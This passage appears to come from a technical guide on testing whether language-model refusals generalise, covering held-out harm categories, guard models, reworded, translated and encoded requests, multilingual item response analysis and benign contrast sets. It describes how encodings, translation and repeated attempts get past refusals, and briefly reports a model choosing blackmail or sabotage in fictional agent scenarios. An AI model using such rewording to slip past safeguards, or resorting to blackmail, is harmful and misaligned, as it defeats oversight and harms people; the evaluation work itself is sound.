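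The ratio is unreliable if the starting model has little room to improve. In the example, fine-tuning achieved 24 of the 40 points of possible improvement on held-out harm (60%) and 48 of the 60 on trained harm (80%). The ratio is 0.5 if developers compare points and 0.75 if they compare percentages. Neither is the right answer, so developers should report the starting rates along with whichever ratio they use. It is better to avoid the problem by choosing held-out typologies that the starting model often helps with. An average over a handful of typologies is still uncertain, however many requests there are.

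Fine-tuning can also change refusals regardless of what the examples teach. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained two Llama models to resist jailbreaks, and gave copies of each the same amount of training on ordinary harmless prompts. In the smaller model, safety training on the hardest prompts reduced the jailbreak success rate from 20.1% to 1.1%, an apparent improvement of 19 points. But the rate also fell to 11.8% in the copy trained on ordinary prompts, so only 10.7 points can be credited to the safety examples. In the larger model, the ordinary training made jailbreaks slightly more successful. A developer with the computing budget should use a control copy trained on ordinary prompts for H₀ and R₀ instead of the untouched starting model.

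### Transfer between kinds of harm

Training on one kind of harm often increases refusal of others. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the starting-model problem by using a version of Mistral 7B that they had trained only to be helpful. They wrote four sets of ethical principles, had another model revise replies to follow each set, and fine-tuned the Mistral model on 500 of these safety examples mixed with 500 ordinary ones. For some models, the safety examples covered many kinds of harm. For others, they were all about harassment or all about illegal acts, and the researchers removed examples that also belonged to particular other categories, such as weapons.

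The narrowly trained models did significantly better than the starting model on HarmBench as a whole and on the categories that the researchers had filtered out. HarmBench has only harmful requests, though, so a general increase in caution would also have raised these scores. It is harder to explain by caution why a model trained on narrow examples with consequentialist reasoning later agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about following moral rules. The training had carried over something more specific than a habit of refusing, although agreeing with an ethical statement is very different from refusing a request. The four sets of principles also ranked differently after narrow training than after broad training, so good results on familiar harms were a poor guide to which principles would transfer best.

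Transfer can be nearly complete for one category and poor for another. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* retrained a small guard model after removing four randomly chosen risk topics from its training data. The table gives the retrained model's F1 scores on those topics.

| Topic | Trained with the topic | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
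| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| False or misleading information | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |

The paper calls the F1 of 62.2% on copyright reasonable for an unseen topic, but it may reflect a serious failure. The data set gives topic labels only to unsafe prompts. If each topic's test set contained no safe prompts, precision was 100% and F1 = 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall. In that case, the guard caught 45% of the copyright prompts, down from 77%.

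*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* concludes that the guard does not rely on memorised words for each topic. That is a fair reading of the other three results, but the guard could still have relied on words associated with harm in general. This would also explain the exception, since a request to reproduce a song or a book chapter rarely contains such words. The fraud result is also weaker evidence than it looks because fraud is a broad topic and the training data still included neighbouring topics such as cyberattacks and private information.

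If refusal transferred perfectly between categories of harm, it would not matter which ones the training examples covered. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki et al., 2025) tested this by adding small numbers of safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, Llama 2 7B averaged 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 chosen at random, and 1.32 with 150 spread evenly over the harm categories. With 500 examples, both methods gave 0.64. Coverage seems to matter somewhat when examples are scarce. But a random sample already covers many categories, so this experiment gives little evidence about what happens when one is missing altogether.

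Research on models' internals gives some reason to expect refusal to extend to kinds of harm left out of training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* found a mechanism shared across harm types, and *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) found a general harm signal as well as signals for particular categories.

### Guard models on unpublished prompts

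Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to know which harms are new to a model, but outsiders can write new prompts and compare a model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on public benchmarks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this for ten guard models, with 1,300 prompts from public data sets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy overall, but got 91.0% of the public prompts right and only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that guard models may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on them.

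Accuracy on the two sets is not directly comparable because the public set had 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set had 135 and 10. A guard that lets almost everything through gets most harmless prompts right, so its accuracy would fall sharply on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young's overall figures can be used to estimate how many harmful prompts each guard caught in each set. The estimate is a range because it depends on how many of the ten harmless new prompts the guard got right.

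| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts than of the old ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught few harmful prompts in either set, and its 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts.

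The new prompts also differed in style, so even the large drops do not show that the guards failed on new kinds of harm. Many prompts placed a request in a business or research setting, and the error rate on the business ones was 96.8% across all ten guards. Some labels are also debatable. In one of Young's examples, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the company's vendor database, which an honest supplier might also ask. The study is good evidence that benchmark scores can greatly overstate how well guards perform, but it cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar harm from that of unfamiliar phrasing. A leave-one-typology-out test can separate the two if the held-out requests have the same mix of styles as the training requests.

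### A general "this sounds bad" signal

A model that passes every step of the ladder, including the new domain, may be tracking harm, or it may have learned to refuse whatever sounds bad. Requests to defraud, stalk or poison someone share surface features, such as a hostile tone, a mention of a victim or a wish for secrecy. A model trained on one kind of harm could learn to refuse requests with these features, and so refuse all the other kinds too.

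An experiment with political requests shows how misleading the transfer can be. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda. The table shows the results for one version, which was trained on about 40,000 harmful political prompts and no harmless ones.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
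| Refusal of new harmful political prompts | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe replies on three general harm benchmarks | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Refusal of safe XSTest prompts | 2.00% | 74.00% |

Training on politics removed more than 99% of the unsafe replies to requests about other harms, which is nearly perfect transfer if only harmful requests count. But the model also refused about three-quarters of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Its average score, which gives equal weight to safe replies on harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones, fell from 86% to 63%, so it had become worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts. Refusing whatever sounds bad would explain these results, as would blanket caution, but refusal based on actual harm would not.

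Every political prompt in the training data ended in a refusal, so the model had no reason to be selective. When López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless prompts and the model's own verified answers to a similar training set, the XSTest refusal rate was only 5.2%, though unsafe replies were modestly more common than when the added answers came from another source. Refusal can therefore transfer without causing false refusals on this scale. Gupta and colleagues also found false refusals, with a narrower cue. After training only on harmful jailbreak prompts, their models refused 74% to 94% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 14% to 22% before training. The refusal rates of the control copies rose by no more than 10 percentage points.

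A model can also correctly judge that a prompt is harmful without identifying what is wrong with it. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from the lists of harms that models used to classify unsafe content. Gemini 2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini tended to assign prompts about the missing harms to one of the remaining categories.

If the harmless requests in a test are easy to tell from the harmful ones, the test will not reveal a model that simply refuses whatever sounds bad. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on harm categories held out of the probe's training. It reports an AUC of 1.00 across the 14 categories of BeaverTails, where harmful and harmless prompts are easy to separate. On XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share surface features, one category fell below that near-perfect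 score. A test on held-out categories is therefore most informative if some of its harmful requests sound bland and some of its harmless ones sound alarming.

A developer can also measure how much of the transfer could be explained by wording alone. This requires training the surface baseline on exactly the same reduced data as the refusal model, then running it on the held-out typology. Suppose a word-count classifier trained without any requests about fake-invoice fraud still marks 70% of the harmful ones for refusal. If the refusal model declines 84%, that is little evidence that it learned more than wording.

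### Do reasons transfer better than examples?

A refusal example shows the model how to respond to one request, while written policies and explanations also give reasons, which might help the model handle harms that the examples leave out. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) wrote five short policies, including one on fraud and deception, and had a group of AI agents reason through them before answering 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 ordinary ones. They fine-tuned two models on this reasoning and compared them with models trained on existing safe replies that contained no reasoning. They tested both sets of models on new prompts from the same source, 200 unsafe prompts from real users, and jailbreaks.

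Kumarage and colleagues report that the policy-based data improved safety on unfamiliar prompts and jailbreaks, with acceptable rates of false refusal. But the two conditions differed in the source of the replies as well as in the reasoning, so the reasoning may not account for all of the improvement. The real users' prompts were new in style and topic, but training covered every policy, so the experiment did not test whether refusal extends to a kind of harm left out of training.

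Kim and Kim made a cleaner comparison by keeping the prompts the same and editing only the replies. Their Llama model answered 48% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on bare refusals and 71% after training on explanations alone. It answered 80% when the explanations named the particular act in the request and 66% when they were generic. Under every type of training, it complied with between 2% and 4% of AdvBench's harmful requests. These results suggest that training on specific reasons makes a model rely less on how a request sounds, but this experiment also did not leave any kind of harm out of training.

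Studies outside refusal training report similar results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied an Anthropic model that sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage when acting as an agent in fictional scenarios. Training on examples of good conduct in similar scenarios cut the rate of such acts from 22% to 15%. Training on replies that also discussed the ethical reasons cut it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well even though it did not resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios close to the test could improve the test score without improving separate measures of misconduct. For guard models, *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes training on written reasoning as critical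 to performance outside the training domain.

OpenAI found contrary evidence on a related method, which trains a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems before the final stages of training. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the two kinds of document gave similar results in realistic chat and agent tests. Anthropic did see gains from documents about its model's intended character, so the outcome may depend on the documents, the model or the later training. Neither company's experiments tested refusal of a kind of harm left out of training.

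A developer could answer this question for a particular refusal model by leaving one category of harm out of its training data (leave-one-typology-out training). They would train two versions on the same prompts, one with bare refusals and one with refusals that give specific reasons, and compare how each handles harmful and harmless requests from the omitted category. Because replies with reasons are longer, a third version trained on equally long but generic explanations would show whether the extra text alone caused any difference.

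## Does refusal hold when the same request is reworded, translated or encoded?

Testing on a held-out typology changes the harm to see whether the model still refuses. Developers can also keep the harm the same and change how the request is written, which tests whether refusal is invariant to cues. These changed requests are called obfuscated inputs, and they keep the original meaning in a different form. Simple, well-known transformations are enough here because the aim is to measure the model's refusal, not to find ones that defeat it. The table applies five of them to the question "How do I bake bread at home?"

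| Transformation | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "What should I do to make a loaf in my own kitchen?" | The new wording may be milder or vaguer |
| Change of register | "hey how do i make bread at my place" | The tone may suggest a different kind of user |
| Change of tense | "How did people bake bread at home?" | It may ask for history instead of instructions |
| Translation | "¿Cómo hago pan en casa?" | The translation may be wrong, or the model may know the language poorly |
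| Simple encoding (each letter moved 13 places along the alphabet) | "Ubj qb V onxr oernq ng ubzr?" | The model may be unable to read it |

Paraphrasing is the cleanest test of whether a model refuses based on keywords, because it changes the words but keeps the request in ordinary English that the model can process. Translation and encoding remove more cues, but the model may process the resulting text poorly, and its refusal training may never have included such text.

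### Comparing decisions request by request

Average refusal rates can hide changes that cancel out. If a model refuses 80 of 100 requests in their original wording and 80 of the paraphrases, the paraphrases may have changed none of its decisions or as many as 40, with 20 refusals becoming answers and 20 answers becoming refusals. Testers should compare the model's responses to the two versions of each request and count changes in both directions.

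Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, rewrote 370 harmful requests in four ways and tested them on five models. The new versions were a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. The researchers compared each type of rewording with the originals on each model, and only 6 of these 20 comparisons showed a reliable change in the rate of unsafe replies, mostly a decrease. But between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. Chance variation in the models' output explains little of this, because no request changed from safe to unsafe when the researchers sent the original wording five times to two of the models.

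Models can also be inconsistent about harmless requests. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, generated five variants of each of 2,000 harmless requests, some in a different register. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but the paper's "confusion rate" was 40.9% for Mistral and 0.4% for Qwen. The rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how differently a model processes the prompts it refuses and similar ones it answers, not just on how often its decisions conflict. A clearer measure would be the share of requests for which the model answers some versions and refuses others.

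### The model may not have read the request

A model that does not refuse an encoded request may have failed to decode it. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026), Mistral 7B responded to one encoded request with instructions for folding a paper aeroplane. The study sent five small open models 300 harmful requests rewritten in six unusual forms. An automated judge sorted the replies into harmful compliance, safe responses, comprehension failures and unclear cases. With plain text, 22.9% of replies were harmful and 0.3% were comprehension failures. With a standard text encoding, 0.1% were harmful and 65.6% were comprehension failures.

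In 343 cases, a model gave a harmful reply to the plain request. Encoding the request turned 299 of these cases into comprehension failures and only 34 into safe responses. A tester who counted only harmful replies would have wrongly concluded that encoding made the models much safer. The judge found comprehension failures more often than a human annotator did, so the 65.6% rate of comprehension failures may be too high, but the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion that encoding mainly stopped the models from understanding the requests.

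Translated requests can also produce non-harmful answers that aren't genuine refusals. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four fairly small models. It classed 40.0% as genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that low rates of harmful replies in Yoruba often reflected poor comprehension, and it recommends reporting comprehension rates alongside refusal rates.

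A refusal doesn't prove that the model understood the request. A model that answers "I can't help with that" could be responding to the harm in the request or to a string of strange characters.

### The comprehension check

A comprehension check measures whether a model can read text in a given form. The developer takes harmless requests similar in length and vocabulary to the harmful ones, puts them into that form, and asks the model in a separate conversation to restate each one in plain English. A good check also includes some plain text, which the model should restate almost perfectly, and some meaningless text, which it should not be able to restate.

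Scoring should allow for small errors in the restatement. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, at first required the restatement to match or contain the original text exactly. When they relaxed this rule, 328 results across two models changed from "could not decode" to "decoded".

Developers could instead ask the model to restate the harmful requests, but it might refuse, and a refusal would look like a failure to read. Harmless text is usually a good substitute. Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured reading ability on both kinds of request for four models and four encodings. The results for harmful and harmless requests differed by at most 2 percentage points in 15 of the 16 combinations and by 10 points in the other.

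### Refusal among requests the model can read

The corrected measure leaves out requests that the model cannot read:

corrected refusal rate = (readable harmful requests refused) / (readable harmful requests)

Suppose a developer encodes both requests in each of 200 matched pairs and counts a pair as readable if the model can restate the encoded harmless request. The figures below are invented.

| | Pairs | Harmful refused, plain | Harmful refused, encoded | Harmless refused, plain | Harmless refused, encoded |
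|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 120 | 108 (90%) | 96 (80%) | 6 (5%) | 18 (15%) |
| Unreadable | 80 | 72 (90%) | 16 (20%) | 4 (5%) | 16 (20%) |
| All | 200 | 180 (90%) | 112 (56%) | 10 (5%) | 34 (17%) |

Among harmful requests that the model can read, the refusal rate falls from 90% to 80%. The uncorrected rate, which includes requests it cannot read, falls from 90% to 56%. Most of that larger drop comes from the unreadable requests, so the uncorrected rate overstates how much refusal depends on the original form. The model refuses 20% of unreadable requests whether they are harmful or not, as one would expect if it cannot tell what they say.

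A developer who knows only the overall proportion of text that the model can read, c, can still estimate the corrected rate. If r is the refusal rate for all encoded harmful requests and q is the refusal rate for text that the model cannot read, the corrected rate is (r − (1 − c)q) / c. In this example, it is (0.56 − 0.4 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8. The developer has to measure q for each model, because one model may refuse unreadable text while another may answer a question that isn't in the text.

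The corrected rate has a selection problem, since the requests that a model can read are probably shorter and simpler than the rest. The table therefore compares the encoded requests with the plain versions of the same 120, and developers should report the uncorrected figures too. The correction may also make little difference. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, a later experiment, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated different parts of each harmful request. Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate differed by 5.3 percentage points depending on which part was translated, both for Spanish and for Chinese. In a separate check, Gemini could recover the content of 70.4% of all the prompts. Among requests where it could recover both versions, the differences were 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese, so poor comprehension probably did not cause them. They could still be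 due to chance, because neither of the original differences was statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests.

### Harmless requests need the same transformation

Testers can detect a model that refuses anything oddly formatted only by giving it harmless requests in the same format. Zhang, Xu and colleagues gave four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. They then replaced some letters with similar-looking ones from another alphabet and added a sentence saying the text was encoded.

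| Model | Harmful refused, plain | Harmless refused, plain | Harmful refused, encoded | Harmless refused, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

The models refused between 91% and 99% of encoded harmful requests, but they differed in how often they refused harmless ones. Llama refused every type of encoded request equally often, while Qwen refused harmful requests 61 percentage points more often than harmless ones. The judge counted replies as refusals even if they only repeated or ignored the request, so some of these figures may reflect confusion as well as caution. Leaving out the replies that repeated the request hardly changed the gap between harmful and harmless requests for any of the four models.

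Llama's main problem was the sentence saying that the text was encoded, not the encoding itself. When the researchers added that sentence to unencoded text, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests. Qwen refused 12%, about the same as without the sentence. Developers who use such a sentence should therefore also test it with plain text, and they should try more than one encoding. With a bold version of the ordinary alphabet, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so it could distinguish them to some extent.

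Including harmless requests in a test can also show an improvement that harmful requests alone would not. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested Tülu after each of three successive training stages. Between the first and last, its refusal rate for harmful requests with substituted letters fell from 99% to 94%, but its false refusals fell from 79% to 48%. Overall, the model had become much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

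Including harmless requests in translation tests helps distinguish a loss of refusal from a general loss of ability. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models often answered harmful requests in languages with little training data while still answering harmless ones, so they could still follow instructions. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested models that take spoken requests. Mixing two languages reduced their compliance with harmless requests from 70.9% to 55.7%. Poor comprehension alone would also have reduced harmful answers, but the share of harmful requests that got them rose from 16.4% to 20.9%.

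### 61 model configurations in ten languages

An unsafe reply to a Swahili request could be due to a weak model, a difficult request, general trouble with Swahili, or a problem with that particular request in Swahili. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. They sent each configuration 315 prompts in ten languages, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 judged whether the replies were safe.

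The analysis uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together, from which students got which questions right. Here the models are the students, and a safe reply is a right answer. The analysis has four main parameters.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| β | How difficult the prompt is in English |
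| γ | How much difficulty a language adds to every prompt |
| τ | How much further difficulty one prompt has in one language |

For prompt i, model j and language L, the probability of a safe reply is

P(safe) = σ( α(i) · [ θ(j) + δ(j, L) − β(i) − γ(L) − τ(i, L) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The term α lets some prompts separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply, and δ lets a model be better or worse in a particular language. Suppose that α = 1, δ = 0, θ = 1 and β = 0. In English, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the probability of a safe reply is σ(1), or 73%. In a language where γ = 0.5 and τ = 1, it is σ(−0.5), or 38%.

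The replies alone can't determine how to divide the extra difficulty between γ and τ, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from all its τ values leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore picked 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and kept their τ values close to zero. They also assumed most other τ values were small.

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model gave unsafe replies more often in English than in any other language. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones, so the result reflects three model families more than 22 independent cases. Grok gave unsafe replies 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. On a second data set, 22 of 53 configurations showed the same pattern, this time including more GPT models and fewer Grok ones.

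Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in Bengali than in English because it understood less. They had another model look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's replies, such as a request for a translation. It found them in about 2% of replies in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Leaving these replies out changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point, and English remained the least safe. However, the check counted any refusal as understanding, so it would miss cases where Grok refused text it did not understand. The study also had no harmless requests for comparison, so it does not show whether Grok recognises harm better in Bengali or is just more cautious in it.

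After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, the two languages with the least training data. In the other seven languages, the figure was 17% to 27%. The largest of these prompt-specific differences (τ) tended to involve physical crimes such as theft. Models were also more likely to give both safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt in languages with little training data.

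The researchers then held out each language in turn and used the others to predict which replies in it would be safe. The item response model had an AUC of 0.875 with or without τ, which can't be estimated for a language that is not in the data. Using each model's average safety gave 0.701, and language-specific averages did no better than chance (0.5) because there were no data on the held-out language. The item response model's predictions must therefore have come from general differences between models and between prompts, which evidently carry over to new languages quite well. The study didn't include a fairer comparison, which would have combined each model's average with each prompt's average in the other languages. The high AUC shows that the same models and prompts tend to produce unsafe replies in each language, but not that refusal is invariant, since it could still be much less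 common in some languages than in others.

### Is the transformed request still harmful?

A mistranslation can make a harmful request harmless. Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers check 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts, and the checkers found noticeable problems in 11%. One Bengali translation turned a question about how to hot-wire a car into one about how to warm it up. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but severe mistranslations were over-represented among the most extreme values.

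Paraphrasing can also remove the harm from a request, as with Golchin and Wetter's removal of overt wording from AdvBench. In the experiment with 370 requests, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each new version kept the original intent. It judged that 91.9% of paraphrases, 93.8% of translations and 94.1% of mixed-language versions did, but only 82.4% of indirect questions. Such judgments are unreliable. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), a judge marked 6.7% of the prompts it considered harmful in English as benign after translation, but its labels also differed from the data set's own on 11.3% of the English prompts.

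If translation makes even a few harmful requests harmless, the resulting drop in refusals can be as large as many of the effects that testers hope to measure. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and 6% of the harmful requests become harmless when translated. Its refusal rate will fall by 0.06 × (90 − 5) = 5.1 percentage points, even if its refusals track harm just as well in the new language.

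People who know the language well can catch these errors. Before any model sees a transformed request, at least two of them should read it and write down what it asks for without looking at the original. They then compare it with the original and decide whether the developer's policy still calls for a refusal. If they disagree, the developer should rewrite the request or drop it. The harmless requests need the same check, since a clumsy translation can make them sound sinister. Translators should also flag a harmful phrase that is hard to translate instead of softening it, as *IndicSafe* (2026) instructs. Simple encodings need less work, because a program can reverse them and confirm that the text is unchanged.

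### Ordinary paraphrases and optimised attacks

An invariance test uses versions of a request prepared without knowing how the model would respond, while an attack test is a search for a version that works, often over hundreds of attempts. If a model wrongly answers 1% of ordinary paraphrases and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one failure in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A model that correctly refuses 99% of paraphrases could therefore still fail the attack test on most requests.

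Trying even five versions of a request makes a large difference. Zhou and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to 10.2% of requests on average across the five versions, but 27.8% of requests got an unsafe reply in at least one version. The average better reflects how the model usually decides, but a persistent user can try several versions, so the higher figure is a better guide to what they could obtain.

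A failure on an ordinary paraphrase is easier to interpret than a failure on an optimised prompt. If the harm is the same and the text is easy to read, the model's decision must have depended on something in the wording. An optimised prompt may contain strings or elaborate set-ups that hardly ever occur in normal use, and it may have lost the original intent. Repeated attempts also make a failure harder to interpret, since someone who gets 200 tries could fool even a bank clerk who understands fraud well. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that differences in attack success rates between models often do not show which is safer, because the tests behind them measured different things.

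A model can pass an attack test just by being cautious about every request, but developers still need these tests before release because some users will look for weaknesses.

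## Does the model answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones?

A model that refuses almost everything will also refuse paraphrased requests and new kinds of harmful request. Developers can detect such a model with a benign contrast set, which contains harmless requests that share cues with harmful ones. Ordinary harmless questions are a poor substitute because they rarely trigger false refusals. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences against jailbreaks, Self-Reminder and RPO, on science, maths and coding questions, and average refusal rates stayed below 1%. On XSTest's safe prompts, the same defences raised refusal rates by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points.

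### Keep the cue and remove the harm

A tester writes a contrast item by putting a cue that the model may have learned into a request that clearly deserves an answer. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe questions of each of ten types by hand for XSTest in 2023. Some use a word with a second meaning, like "coke", or a figure of speech, like killing time. Others keep the violent meaning but give it a harmless target, such as weeds, or a harmless setting, such as a video game. The rest include definitions, historical events and questions about the private details of fictional characters.

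Results for each type of question help locate a shortcut. Llama 2 with its original system prompt outright refused 96% of the questions with a harmless setting, but only 12% of those about public information. When Röttger and colleagues removed the system prompt, outright refusals across the whole set fell from 38% to 14%. Developers should therefore test a model with the system prompt it will use in deployment.

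The safe prompts aren't enough on their own, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. An early Mistral 7B model refused outright only 0.8% of them, but it also complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model tested. XSTest therefore includes 200 unsafe prompts, each a small edit of a safe one. Of the 250 safe prompts, 150 each have their own unsafe counterpart, and the other 100, on discrimination and privacy, share the remaining 50.

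OKTest, from *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024), is a similar set of safe questions. The Llama model that Kim and Kim trained on standard refusals answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts and 41% of OKTest's, so its false refusals were not limited to one set.

### OR-Bench and later results

Writing contrast items by hand is slow, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write harmful requests and rewrite each one as five harmless requests that another model might refuse. In early attempts, the model often added a word like "legal" to a harmful request or set it in a film. The researchers told it to avoid both, which also kept out words that would have marked the requests as harmless. Three other models then voted on whether each result was harmless. This produced about 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, and the researchers added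 600 harmful ones to detect models that answer everything.

The voting models wrongly passed 16% of harmful prompts and wrongly rejected 4% of harmless ones. If 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, which Cui and colleagues consider an overestimate, the share afterwards would be

(100 × 0.16) / (900 × 0.96 + 100 × 0.16) = 1.8%

An error rate of 1.8%, or 1,440 of 80,000 prompts, is small for the full set, but it could matter more for OR-Bench's hard subset, which consists of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused. Models are more likely to refuse a harmful prompt that was mislabelled as harmless than a truly harmless one, so choosing prompts that models refused also tends to pick out the mislabelled ones. If 200 of the 1,440 ended up in the hard subset, a model would be right to refuse about a fifth of it. Testers should read the subset's prompts for such mistakes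 before using it.

Cui and colleagues wrote in 2024 that XSTest had become too easy for models like Llama 3 70B, which answered nearly all of its safe prompts. But XSTest can still detect damage from further fine-tuning, such as the sharp rise in false refusals after López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models, some of them several years old. The table shows five of its results on OR-Bench.

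| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused four in ten harmless prompts and still gave unsafe replies to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both measures, so a model can avoid unsafe replies without refusing many harmless prompts. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the false refusal rate and the unsafe reply rate was −0.03.

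Cui and colleagues had found a very different pattern in 32 models from 2024 and earlier. Models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The two studies used different models and measures, and Cui and colleagues took their harmless prompts from the hard subset. For harmful prompts, they counted refusals, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe replies. A model that answers a harmful prompt with harmless advice would therefore count as failing to refuse in Cui and colleagues' study but as behaving safely in Al Hasan and Biswas's.

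Al Hasan and Biswas also found false refusals that a list of violent verbs would miss. On another benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts about Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to answer someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. A general benchmark will not cover every cue that triggers false refusals, so developers also need contrast items based on their own training data.

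### Why matched pairs are stronger than separate lists

Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests about fraud and 100 harmless ones about cooking. A model that refuses anything about fraud gets every item right. Lists on the same subject are better, but they may still differ in length, style or source. A matched pair removes most of these differences. Kim and Kim compare "How do I blow up a house?" with "How do I blow up a balloon?" Their Llama model refused both after training on standard refusals. On separate lists, this would count as one success and one failure, but the pair shows that the model's decision did not depend on what the user wanted to blow up.

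The pair score is the share of pairs in which the model refuses the harmful member and answers the harmless one. Let aᵢ be the harmful member of pair i and bᵢ the harmless one, and let R be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. For n pairs,

pair score = (1/n) Σ R(aᵢ) · (1 − R(bᵢ))

Testers also need a rule for replies that neither refuse nor fully comply.

The next table uses invented models and 200 pairs. In 100 pairs, both requests contain an alarming word, and in the other 100, neither does.

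| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless answered | Average | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses if it sees an alarming word | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Refuses at random half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
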